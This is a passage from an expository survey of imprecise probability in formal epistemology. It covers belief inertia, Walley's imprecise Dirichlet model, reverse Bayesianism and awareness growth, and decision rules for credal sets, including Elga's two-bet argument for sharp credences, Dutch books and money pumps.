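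A precise Bayesian can also start with Beta(400,480) and learn slowly. Vallinder thinks the problem is worse for those who say that evidence requires imprecise credences, because their view obliges an agent to include every function that her evidence does not exclude, and so all the slow-learning ones. The precise view at most permits her to adopt one of these.

Vallinder then argues that the problem extends far beyond coins. Suppose a rational person's credal set contains exactly the functions compatible with her evidence. Before she has any evidence, very little can rule out a function. She should be disposed to match her credence to a known chance, but this only tells her what to believe if she learns the chance. The same goes for trusting experts, and for inferring from a coin's shape that it is fair. Her initial credence in any claim that could be true or false is therefore vacuous.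 To narrow it, she would have to learn the claim itself, its chance, or the opinion of someone she knows to be an expert. But her credence that someone is an expert is also vacuous, as is her credence in the physical theory on which the time of day makes no difference to a coin toss. He concludes that her credence in every proposition will remain vacuous unless her evidence logically entails the proposition or its negation.

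His example of an ordinary belief is that his friend Jakob, who loves spicy food, will have phaal, an extremely hot curry, for dinner tonight. A credence of 0.001 seems too low and 0.9 too high, yet on this view nothing rules out either. A few comparisons still hold, such as that four heads in a row are more likely than five, but most do not.

The argument is strong against holding both that evidence always determines a unique credal set and that this set includes every probability function the evidence doesn't exclude. Vallinder says it is not an objection to credal sets as such. The first claim might survive without the second if some initial sets are simply rational and others are not, as many precise Bayesians say about initial probability functions. But Joyce criticised precise Bayesians for going beyond the evidence in just this way, and Vallinder adds that anyone who takes this line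 still has to show that none of the rational sets is inert. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, points out the further problem that a person's beliefs can depend on whether she thought of a new possibility before or after the evidence came in.

### Removing the functions that cannot learn

The simplest remedy is to ban vacuous credences, which Susanna Rinard argued in 2013 are never legitimate. A ban is enough for two hypotheses with an agreed likelihood ratio, but Vallinder's theorem shows that it is not enough for the coin, where the starting interval from 0.4 to 0.6 was already fairly narrow. The ban also rules out the state of belief that Chandler's argument favoured, the only one that treats a quantity the same way under every description.

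Another remedy is to keep the vacuous starting point but change the learning rule so that it discards functions that predicted the evidence badly. Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo have each proposed such rules. The version Vallinder discusses drops every function that gave the evidence a probability below some threshold. He objects that the order in which a person learns things can affect what she ends up believing, and that she may have no functions left. Both problems can arise when a coin lands heads in five of ten tosses. If she thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant, no function in her set can give the exact sequence a probability above 1/252, or about 0.004. With a threshold of 0.01, learning the whole sequence at once empties her set. If she learns the results one toss at a time, the function for a fair coin gives each result a probability of 1/2 and survives.

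A relative threshold avoids this. She could keep the functions that gave all her evidence so far at least half the probability that the best of them gave it. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. The function that was certain of the first hypothesis gave the evidence the highest probability, 0.9. Functions that gave that hypothesis less than about 0.44 gave the evidence a probability below 0.45, so she drops them. After conditioning the rest, her credence runs from 0.875 to 1. One piece of evidence has taken her from no opinion to near certainty, a large change for someone who started out so cautious. If she keeps functions that did at least a tenth as well as the best, she drops none and remains vacuous. If she keeps only the best, as Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler suggested in 1993, she becomes certain. The evidence does not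 determine which fraction to use, so she has to choose it on other grounds. Bradley's *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* (2022) argues that a small change to the learning rule overcomes inertia but satisfies only a weaker form of coherence.

Sarah Moss argued in 2021 that some requirements of rationality apply to a credal set as a whole, not to its individual members. In the coin example, none of the beta distributions is unreasonable on its own, but such a requirement could rule out the whole set because no amount of evidence narrows it. But someone still has to specify the requirement, and it can't come from the evidence.

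Vallinder thinks it more promising to add weights to the functions, or to grade how confident the person is in each range. After 500 heads and 500 tails, she could be much more confident that the probability of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6, although her set still includes probabilities in both ranges. She would then have learned something even though her interval had not moved. But Carr argues that a credal set with weights amounts to a second-order probability.

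### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's own solution for repeated observations, which he published in 1996, limits how slowly the functions may learn. Bradley describes the kind of function it needs by two numbers, the starting probability of heads, g, and a number s that determines how much evidence it takes to change it. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

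(s × g + k) / (s + n)

Suppose a coin lands heads k times in n tosses. A beta distribution with parameters a and b, where a + b = s, gives heads a starting probability of g = a/s. After the tosses, the probability of heads is (k + sg)/(n + s), which is an average of the starting probability, with weight s, and the observed frequency, with weight n. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (Dirichlet distributions extend beta distributions to more than two outcomes) fixes s and lets g take every value between 0 and 1. The probability of heads then ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

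| | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads next, before any tosses | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Heads next, after 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Heads next, after 70 heads in 100 tosses | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Lowest probability that the first two tosses match | 0.67 | 0.55 |

A person who uses the model starts with a vacuous credence about the next toss but still learns, so a vacuous interval for one event does not guarantee inertia. In Joyce's coin example, the credence is inert because the set of probabilities also allows every opinion about how one toss bears on another.

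The imprecise Dirichlet model also gives the same answer however we list the possibilities, unlike an even spread. In one of Vallinder's examples, an urn holds a hundred marbles of unknown colours. Suppose we draw ten marbles, putting each back, and seven are black. With s = 2, an even spread gives black a probability of about 0.67 if the list is black and not black, and 0.60 if it is the eleven basic colour words of English. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives 0.58 to 0.75 with either list.

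The last row of the table shows that the model assumes an opinion about the coin. With s = 2, every function gives at least 2/3 to the possibility that the first two tosses match, so a person who claims to know nothing about the coin should be willing to risk almost $2 to win $1 on a match. A larger s weakens this opinion but makes her learn more slowly, and no value of s removes it. Bradley says the speed of learning is arguably a matter of epistemic taste. If so, the evidence does not require her to use any particular credal set, and Vallinder thinks defenders of imprecise credences may have to accept this. They could still object that precise Bayesians make her go much further beyond her evidence than she needs to. But a precise Bayesian who starts from Beta(1,1) has also chosen s = 2, and differs from her only in also choosing a value for g.

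## Possibilities nobody had listed: growth of awareness

None of the learning rules discussed so far can add to the list of states they start from. Suppose Nora hears a noise in her loft and gives the wind a probability of 0.6 and a mouse 0.4. Then it occurs to her that it might be a bird. Conditioning cannot take her to an opinion that includes the bird, because it only removes states and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If we say that she gave a bird a probability of zero all along, conditioning keeps it at zero whatever she hears.

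A credal set has the same limitation. Even the widest possible set over wind and mouse contains only functions whose probabilities for the two add up to 1, so none of them gives any probability to another cause of the noise.

It would also be wrong to say that she gave the bird zero probability. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain of its negation and would bet all her wealth against the event. Someone who has never thought of the event has no opinion about its negation either. Economists and philosophers call this state unawareness, and the step out of it awareness growth.

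### Adding a possibility or splitting one

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* illustrates two forms of awareness growth with a trip to the cinema. You think tonight's film is in French or German and is a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Realising that it could also be a drama is an expansion, because it adds two possibilities incompatible with the original four. If you realise instead that the language could be easy or difficult, you split each of the original four in two, which is a refinement.

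In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) define a state by the consequence each available act would have, so a discovery can either add states or divide existing ones. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine by adding five new states. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight by splitting each original state in two. Syphilis was a new consequence for Europeans after Columbus, whereas trading in options was a new act with familiar consequences, namely gains and losses of money.

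People can also discover that an act may have a consequence they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew of the bowls and of the disease but saw no connection, so the state in which the bowls helped spread the disease was on their list with a probability of zero.

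### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø propose one rule for all these cases, which they call reverse Bayesianism. When someone becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Nora thought the wind one and a half times as probable as a mouse, and she should still think so. If she gives the bird 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the old proportion:

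wind: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

mouse: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The name fits because conditioning reverses the step. If she later rules out the bird, dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.8 restores 0.6 and 0.4. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so their probabilities do not change. If she realises that the mouse could be a house mouse or a field mouse, the probabilities of those two must add up to 0.4.

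Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. They assume that she maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and that the discovery does not change how she ranks lotteries with known chances. They also assume that if two options pay the same in all the new states, the discovery does not change her preference between them. Suppose a gamble gains Nora 2 if the noise is the wind and loses her 3 if it is a mouse. Its expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so she is indifferent between taking and refusing it. Now let the gamble pay nothing if the noise is a bird. Taking and refusing it have the same result in that case, so she should still be indifferent. Her new probabilities w for the wind and m for a mouse must then satisfy 2w = 3m, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. This last assumption resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, and people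 who reject that principle because of Ellsberg's urn may reject this assumption too.

The rule does not determine how much probability the bird should get. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory does not specify where a person's initial probabilities come from either. They are right, but an ordinary Bayesian needs such a starting point only once, whereas Nora needs a new one after every discovery. If she sees no basis for an exact figure, she could use a credal set in which the bird's probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. The wind's probability would then range from 0.42 to 0.54 and the mouse's from 0.28 to 0.36, and the ratio of wind to mouse would be 3 to 2 in every probability function in the set.

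### When the discovery bears on the old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule cannot hold in general, because a new idea may itself make one old possibility more likely relative to another. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working. You conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, and you now think it more likely that they are just good friends.

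Suppose you first gave an affair 0.8 and friendship 0.2, and now give the party 0.5. If the other possibilities keep their ratio, an affair now has 0.4 and friendship without a party has 0.1. But if the people planning the party are friends, friendship has 0.6 in total, and its ratio to an affair has gone from 1:4 to 3:2. The rule fails for "they are friends" but holds for the more specific possibility "they are friends and there is no party". Karni and Vierø stated the rule for states, which are the most specific possibilities, and Steele and Stefánsson accept that it may be defensible for states.

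Their refinement example is harder to accommodate. You give a thriller and a comedy a probability of 1/2 each, and then you realize that the film's language could be easy or difficult. The owner of the cinema is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. If easy language has a probability of 0.9, and a thriller has a probability of 0.7 given easy language and 0.2 given difficult language, the probability of a thriller becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. You have added no possibilities to the original four, yet the ratio of the thriller's probability to the comedy's is no longer 1:1.

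A defender of the rule might say that you reasoned badly at first, since you already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you could not have drawn the inference without the idea of language difficulty. The defender might instead split the episode into a growth of awareness, which preserves the ratios, and a separate learning step, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, since no new experience prompts it. The split would also mean that the rule hardly constrains your final beliefs, because any change of ratio could be assigned to the second step. The rule would be similarly weak if old propositions became different ones after a discovery, so that nineteenth-century physicists had no opinion about the proposition on the speed of light that Einstein's readers accepted. If a discovery replaced every proposition, no old ratios would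 remain to preserve.

### Two cases with the same form

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no formal restriction can rescue the rule. She compares two cases. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and assign probability 1/2 each to the singer being Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign probability 1/2 each to heads and the lion. Then you find out that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

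| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| After, if the first two keep their ratio | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After, if the first keeps its probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The middle row seems right for the shower, and the last row for the coin, since the picture on the other side doesn't change a fair coin's chance of landing heads. But the two cases have the same structure, because "the singer is a tenant" began as equivalent to "the singer is Bob", just as "tails" began as equivalent to "lion". If we apply the rule to every proposition you had considered, it fails in both cases. In the shower case, "tenant" and "Bob" would have to stay equally probable, so the other tenant would have zero probability.

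Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. News of another tenant will astonish you if you have known Bob and the landlord for years and often stayed in their small flat, but it will hardly surprise you on a first visit to what looks like shared housing. The possibility had not occurred to you in either case, so the difference must lie in some attitude you already had. Perhaps you had a credence in it all along, and ordinary conditioning on whatever brought it to mind explains the change. This is plausible for tenants and coins but less so for relativity, and she sets aside cases that may involve radically new concepts.

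Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates awareness growth into awareness revision, in which a person changes her picture of the possibilities, and belief extension, in which she assigns probabilities to the new picture. He takes Mahtani's cases to show instead that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. The two cases could then differ before any probabilities change, if the tenant is a new name on a list of residents and Stonehenge is a subdivision of tails. But someone still has to judge which description fits each case, and the old probabilities do not settle that.

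### Whether the old opinion still counts

Philosophers have several arguments that people should revise their credences by conditioning on new evidence. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) worked out what six of these arguments imply about awareness growth and found that their implications differ.

Two of the arguments compare plans for revising credences by their expected results. They do not constrain awareness growth, because a person's credences do not cover the ideas she might have, and she cannot consider a specific new idea without already having it. Two others require only a weak form of Reflection, in which her current credence must be an average of her possible later credences, with any weights. This constrains her very little, because no matter how strangely she responds to one idea, she can meet the requirement if she would have responded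 just as strangely in the opposite direction to another. The last two require her to keep her old credences in a refinement but do not constrain expansion.

Pettigrew thinks the requirement for refinements is too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give liberal, centrist and conservative 1/3 each. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. He thinks you may reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have done had you known of them from the start, which raises your credence in "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2. The example depends on spreading credence evenly over a list, so the result changes with how we list the possibilities. Someone who had based her thirds on election results would have no reason to change them, but someone who had based them only on the list has little reason to keep them once the list changes.

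He holds that, in general, a person's credences have authority over her only while she still sees the world through them. Illness, grief or a new idea can make her step back and start again. In an expansion, she has a further reason to give up the exact numbers. If she keeps a credence of 1/3 in each of the three original positions, she will pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. She breaks even if one of the three is right, loses £3 if Jan is a leftist, a position she had not thought of, and can never gain. She must lower her old credences to avoid this, but the argument does not determine by how much or in what proportion.

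Schipper's preliminary note of October 2025 describes how slight doubt about one's initial probabilities can change the old ratios. Suppose someone gives a proposition a probability of 1/2 but has a second-order probability of 0.1 that 2/3 would be better, and she always acts on whichever opinion is most probable. She then becomes aware of a distinction that splits both the proposition and its negation. She can think of ten equally good ways to extend the first opinion to the new possibilities, so each gets 0.09. She can think of only one way to extend the second, which gets 0.1. The most probable opinion is now an extension of the second, so her credence in the proposition jumps from 1/2 to 2/3.

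Schipper presents this as a generalisation of reverse Bayesianism, suited to ideas that transform a person's outlook. The jump in her credence comes from choosing a single winner, much as a popular party can lose an election by splitting its vote among ten candidates. If she had averaged the opinions, her credence would have stayed at about 0.517. Schipper still expects the original rule to be useful in economics, such as for working out how the best menu of contracts changes when people become aware of more possibilities.

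### "Something else"

Nora could have avoided her difficulty by including "something else" on her list from the start. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis, and in 1970 Abner Shimony recommended including one in every list. When she thought of a bird, she would split the catch-all into "a bird" and "something else again", which would refine her existing possibilities instead of adding to them. In one of Schipper's examples, an urn holds red and blue balls and perhaps other colours. Red has a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and a new colour 1/4. After a green ball turns up, red and blue keep their probabilities, and green and the colours still unseen share the remaining 1/4.

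Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all always makes sense. To understand "none of the above", they argue, a person needs some idea of the full range of possibilities to subtract from, and she cannot have this if she cannot describe some of them. They admit that this is a matter of degree and that people have credences in many things they cannot spell out. They also think it far from obvious that rationality requires everyone to have a catch-all, and they prefer a model of belief that leaves this open. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the case against catch-alls fails, and that orthodox Bayesianism implies that all awareness growth is refinement, an increase in a person's power to tell possibilities apart. Even if she is right, we would still need to know whether the old credences should survive, because the examples of the film's language and Jan's politics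 are refinements.

A person can assign an exact probability to a catch-all, in the sense of being willing to bet on it at exact odds. Karni and Vierø (2016) derive from a person's choices a belief about how likely she is to discover consequences that she cannot now imagine. Evidence may or may not support an exact figure. A biologist who has found a new species in about one trap in fifty can use that frequency. But a physicist who wonders whether the true theory of gravity is one that nobody has proposed has few comparable cases, like Knight's manufacturer.

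The likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all is even harder to determine. Suppose a doctor gives illness A a probability of 0.6, illness B 0.3 and "something else" 0.1. A test gives a result that 2% of patients with A have and 1% of patients with B have. To update her probabilities, she also needs the probability of this result if the patient has something else, which is an average over illnesses she hasn't thought of. If that probability is 0, A rises to 0.8. If it is 1, A falls to about 0.10 and "something else" rises to 0.87. In either case, and for any value in between, A stays four times as probable as B, so she can still compare the illnesses she has named. The missing figure matters less when the result is common among patients with the named illnesses. If 80% of patients with A and 40% of those with B had this result, A would end up between 0.69 and 0.8.

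An imprecise value lets the doctor admit that she does not know the missing figure. Karni and Vierø mention a model by Asen Kochov in which a person who knows that her picture of the world may be incomplete has a set of probability functions, and revises it as the picture becomes more precise. But if the doctor lets the likelihood under the catch-all be anything from 0 to 1, she runs into dilation. Suppose a theory has a probability of 0.9 and the catch-all 0.1. The theory then makes ten successful predictions, each of which it had given a probability of 0.9. The functions that gave these results a probability of 1 under the catch-all now give the catch-all a probability of about 0.24, and those that gave the results 0 now give the catch-all 0. After ten successes, the theory's probability has therefore gone from exactly 0.9 to an interval from 0.76 to 1.

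She can prevent this by assuming that the unknown theories would, on average, have assigned each result a probability of at most 0.5. The upper probability of the catch-all then falls to about 0.0003. The assumption may be reasonable when the predictions are so specific that few rivals could match them, but it is an opinion about theories that nobody has formulated.

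## Choosing with a set of probabilities: decision rules, paralysis and the case for sharpness

When a person with a credal set has to choose, different probability functions in the set may give the highest expected value to different options. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Elga, whose example of the stranger with the bag makes imprecise credences look natural, argued in 2010 that no such rule is acceptable. He concluded that a perfectly rational person's credences are always exact, or "sharp".

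### Four rules and a coin

Suppose the probability that a coin lands heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone may take a ticket that returns 1 on heads, a ticket that returns 1 on tails, or 0.45 for certain. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, sets out the main rules she could use:

- Interval dominance excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative.
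- Maximality excludes an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every function in the set.
- E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, permits an option only if at least one function in the set ranks no alternative above it.
- Γ-maximin (the Greek letter gamma stands for the credal set) permits only the options whose lowest expected value is the highest available.

The table adds a fourth option, the heads ticket with an entry fee of 0.1, which separates interval dominance from the others.

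| Option | Expected value | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads ticket | 0.3 to 0.7 | permits | permits | permits | excludes |
| tails ticket | 0.3 to 0.7 | permits | permits | permits | excludes |
| sure 0.45 | 0.45 | permits | permits | excludes | permits |
| heads ticket with fee | 0.2 to 0.6 | permits | excludes | excludes | excludes |

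Whatever the probability of heads, one of the two tickets is worth at least 0.5, so no function ranks the sure 0.45 first and it is not E-admissible. It is maximal, though, because neither ticket beats it under every function. Γ-maximin selects it because each ticket might be worth only 0.3. Interval dominance permits the heads ticket with the fee, even though it is worth 0.1 less than the one without, however the coin lands. Chandler shows that the other three rules never permit an option that is worse than another in every outcome.

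If the person can choose between the tickets by tossing a coin that she knows to be fair, all four rules exclude the sure 0.45, because that plan is worth exactly 0.5 under every function.

E-admissibility is also the only one of these rules for which convexity matters. If the sure payment is raised to 0.55 and the set contains every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.7, the payment is E-admissible, because it is the best option when the probability is 0.5. If the set contains only 0.3 and 0.7, the payment is not E-admissible, because one of the tickets is worth 0.7 at either probability. The other rules give the same results for both sets.

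### The price of caution

Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule, requires the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. Maximality and E-admissibility permit those choices, but they also permit the opposite ones. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Bradley (2019) thinks that a good theory should permit the usual choices and that requiring them would be too strong.

Elga (2012) points out in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that Γ-maximin can also require a person to pay to avoid relevant information. For example, before Lena looks at the painted coin, a bet that gains 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected value of 1. If she sees "X", her lowest probability for heads falls to 0.2, and the bet's lowest expected value is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. If she sees "not X", the lowest value is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6. Because she knows she would refuse the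 bet in either case, Γ-maximin requires her to pay any amount below 1 to keep the coin covered until she has placed her bet.

### Elga's two bets

In his argument, Elga offers two bets on the same event, one immediately after the other. In this example, the event is a coin landing heads, and the credence in heads runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The second column from the right gives each expected value when the probability of heads is x.

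| | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25x | −5 to 12.5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25x − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person knows from the start that both offers are coming. Her opinion about the coin does not change between them, and she cares only about money, valuing each unit equally. Elga's main premise is that refusing both bets would be irrational, because accepting both would leave her better off however the coin lands.

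A precise Bayesian never refuses both bets. She accepts A if x is below 0.6 and B if x is above 0.4, and at least one of these is true for every x. But if an agent's credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, then for each bet, accepting is better on some probability functions in her set and refusing is better on others. A permissive rule such as maximality, applied to one bet at a time, lets her refuse A and then B.

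A stricter rule can prevent this. Under the midpoint rule, she bets as if her credence were the middle of the interval, here 0.45, so she accepts both bets. Elga objects that the rule defeats the purpose of imprecise credences. If her evidence is too poor to support an exact credence, it is odd that it should make a ticket that pays 100 on heads worth exactly 45. Elga credits Sarah Moss with a second objection, that someone who follows the rule need not bet like any precise Bayesian. For example, the midpoints of Ana's intervals for the football match are 2/3 for a win, 1/4 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which add up to 13/12. She would pay that much for three tickets that together return exactly 1.

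### Thinking ahead

Elga originally counted Γ-maximin among the rules that permit refusing both bets. Γ-maximin requires her to refuse either bet when it is offered alone, because the lowest expected values are −5 and −7.5. But several philosophers, including Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that someone who knows both bets are coming can predict her later choice. If she has accepted A, accepting B guarantees her 5, while refusing it leaves her with a bet whose expected value may be as low as −5, so she will accept. If she has refused A, she will refuse B. Her first decision is therefore between both bets and neither, and Γ-maximin requires her to accept A. Elga conceded the point in 2012.

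Chandler proves that someone who follows Γ-maximin will accept at least one of the two bets, whatever her interval for heads. He assumes she is certain that she will choose rationally the second time, remember her first choice and not change her mind about the coin. Under the same assumptions, he shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit her to refuse both. Planning ahead therefore helps only people whose rule settles what they will do next, and those who choose Γ-maximin for this reason must also accept that it can make them pay to avoid information.

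Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that the reply misdescribes people with imprecise credences. Suppose someone is offered, for $0.45, a ticket that returns $1 if it rains in London at midday on a particular day years away. She may buy it, but she could easily have refused with the same evidence and preferences, because she decided on a whim. Mahtani regards this instability as a typical sign of an imprecise credence. If Mahtani is right, a person considering bet A usually cannot predict what she will do about bet B.

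A defender might answer that Γ-maximin describes an ideal reasoner who has no whims. Mahtani replies that ordinary sensible people would not refuse both bets either, and an account of ideal reasoners does not explain why. She makes the same objection to Elga. If rational people have exact credences and stable betting habits, then almost everyone is irrational much of the time, in the everyday sense of the word. If exact credences are compatible with unstable betting, they do not explain why a sensible person would not refuse both bets.

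### Acting in line with earlier choices

Other replies allow a person to accept or refuse either bet on its own but forbid refusing both. In one version, her choices narrow her credal set. When she refuses bet A, she drops every function that recommended accepting it. This leaves an interval from 0.6 to 0.8, so she must accept B. Elga objects that she would be changing her opinion about the coin without any new evidence. By the same reasoning, a person who was free to wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would have to become confident of rain once she put on the poncho.

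Someone with imprecise credences could instead keep them and constrain her actions. She might make a plan when she refuses bet A and carry it out when bet B arrives, or she might judge whole sequences of choices, as Brian Weatherson suggests. Elga answers both proposals with the case of Sally, who considers bet B in two situations, one in which she has just refused bet A and one in which she was never offered it. Her beliefs about the event and the money at stake in her decision about B are the same in both, and she cares only about money. Elga thinks rationality therefore cannot require more of her in one situation than in the other. Some theorists reply that people who stick to their plans satisfy their desires better over time. Elga sees no reason for breaking a plan to count against an action if Sally does not mind breaking it.

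Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas*, compares people with imprecise credences to people in moral dilemmas. As Bradley describes her view, a person acts by identifying with one probability function in her set. She can come to identify with a different one, but this is rare and unlikely to happen between two bets in quick succession. Mahtani accepts that a person who genuinely changes her mind between the bets no longer looks foolish for refusing both.

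*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (Rinard 2015) treats credal sets as philosophers often treat vague words. An action is permissible if every function in the set permits it and impermissible if none does. If only some do, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. Refusing the first of Elga's two bets is indeterminate in this way, and so is refusing the second, but no function permits refusing both, so doing that is definitely impermissible. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts 2013) also answers Elga by treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness.

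Bradley shows that these solutions have trouble accommodating people who dislike unknown odds. Suppose someone chooses between red and blue on Ellsberg's urn, and then between "not red" and "not blue" on a second draw, after the first ball has been returned. No single probability function supports a strict preference for red and then for "not red". The pair of choices is therefore definitely impermissible for Rinard, and Moss can explain it only if people regularly switch functions between the two offers. Rohan Sud's rule, which forbids sequences that no function recommends, also excludes it. A function that makes all the colours equally likely permits the choices as ties, but it would favour blue if the prize on blue went up slightly, whereas someone who dislikes unknown odds may still choose red.

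Moss, Rinard and Sud could deny that a theory of rational choice has to permit Ellsberg's pattern. Bradley warns that they would then lose one of the main motivations for imprecise credences. That is a serious loss for anyone who relies on Ellsberg's urn, but a smaller one for those who think poor evidence is enough to justify imprecise credences.

### Letting her refuse both

Some defenders reject Elga's premise. Levi accepted that his rule could permit a person to refuse both bets, and he saw no obligation to judge two separate decisions by the same probability function. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think it is acceptable for a rule to permit refusing both bets,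 as long as it does not require this.

The premise does not follow from the principle that nobody should choose an option that is worse than another in every state. Chandler notes that the person never faces a single choice between both bets and neither. If offered the two bets as a package, she would accept, since the package is worth 5 under every probability function. Elga admits that he has no further argument for the premise and asks readers to vividly imagine a person who refuses both bets.

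The intuition is strong, because she knew in advance that she would be offered both bets and could have gained 5 for certain. But to do so she would have had to take a bet that she thought might be a bad one, and then take another. How foolish her choices look probably depends on how close together the offers come. She seems careless if they are a minute apart, but if they are a year apart, it is less clear that her second decision should make up for her first.

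### Sure losses and money pumps

In Elga's case the person misses a gain, whereas in the older betting argument for exact credences she faces a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But that argument assumes she will buy or sell each ticket at a single price. She can avoid the Dutch book by setting separate buying and selling prices, like those Cedric Smith described. If her credence in heads runs from 0.1 to 0.8, she will pay at most 0.1 for a ticket that returns 1 on heads and at most 0.2 for one that returns 1 on tails.

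The gap between buying and selling prices also explains why she may refuse Elga's bets. Each bet amounts to paying 10 for a return of 25 if it wins, or 0.4 for a return of 1. A precise Bayesian's prices for heads and tails add up to 1, so at least one of them is above 0.4. Her buying prices add up to only 0.3, so both are below 0.4. The gap protects her from sure losses, but it also makes her miss some sure gains.

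Jon Williamson objects to explaining credences by separate buying and selling prices. He argues that someone may refuse all but very favourable bets out of caution, in which case her prices are weak evidence of what she believes. This counts against reading credences directly from betting behaviour, but it does not restore the Dutch book argument, which requires her to actually trade at a single price.

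A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person with something she considers worse than what she started with. Suppose the undecided person, whose probability for rain runs from 0.3 to 0.6, holds a ticket that pays 1.01 if a fair coin lands heads. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Maximality permits the exchange, because the rain ticket may be worth as much as 0.6. He then offers to exchange the rain ticket for one that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. Maximality permits this too, and if she accepts both offers, she ends up with a ticket that pays 0.01 less on heads than the one she began with.

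He can repeat this with smaller and smaller prizes on the coin. The rule stops her only when the prize falls below 0.6, since every function then gives the rain ticket a higher value than the coin ticket. By then she has lost about two fifths of what her original ticket was worth. Supporters of the argument conclude that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options she prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If she had an exact credence in rain, she would refuse at least one of the exchanges, because no single credence makes both acceptable.

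This is a stronger objection than the Dutch book because having separate buying and selling prices does not prevent it. But in the best-known money pumps, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must make every losing trade if she follows her preferences, whereas the person with the rain ticket may make or decline each trade. Foreseeing the later offers does not require her to decline, either. Under the probability function that gives rain 0.6, the first exchange is worth making if she thinks there is at least a 5% chance that she will keep the rain ticket. She could adopt a policy of never trading for something worse than a ticket she has given up, but then her past choices would affect what she may do now, and Elga's case of Sally is an argument against that.

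Γ-maximin avoids this particular pump because it values the coin ticket at 0.505 and the rain ticket at 0.3. But people meet the same difficulty with goods they cannot compare for reasons unrelated to probability, such as careers in law and music. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following Bradley and Steele, suggests that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no goods are incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion.

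### When several options are permissible

Williamson also argues that imprecise credences lead to paralysis, because different actions may be best according to different functions in the set. But someone who is permitted to do several things can still do one of them. Mahtani's *The Dispositional Account of Credence* considers someone who must name a price for a bet that her neighbour has a tin of sardines in the cupboard. She might name 0.356 on a whim, or 0.357 on another occasion, and neither answer would be a mistake.

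Choosing on a whim is fine for a single choice, but over several choices it can lead people to refuse both of Elga's bets or fall into the money pump. They can instead adopt a policy. In Truman Bewley's model, a person keeps what she has unless an alternative is better under every probability function in her set. She avoids the money pump because she never exchanges her first ticket, but she is also certain to refuse both of Elga's bets. Levi allowed people to choose among the E-admissible options by further considerations, such as which has the best worst case. The worst-case rule would favour the ticket on the fair coin over the one on rain and would reproduce Ellsberg's pattern.

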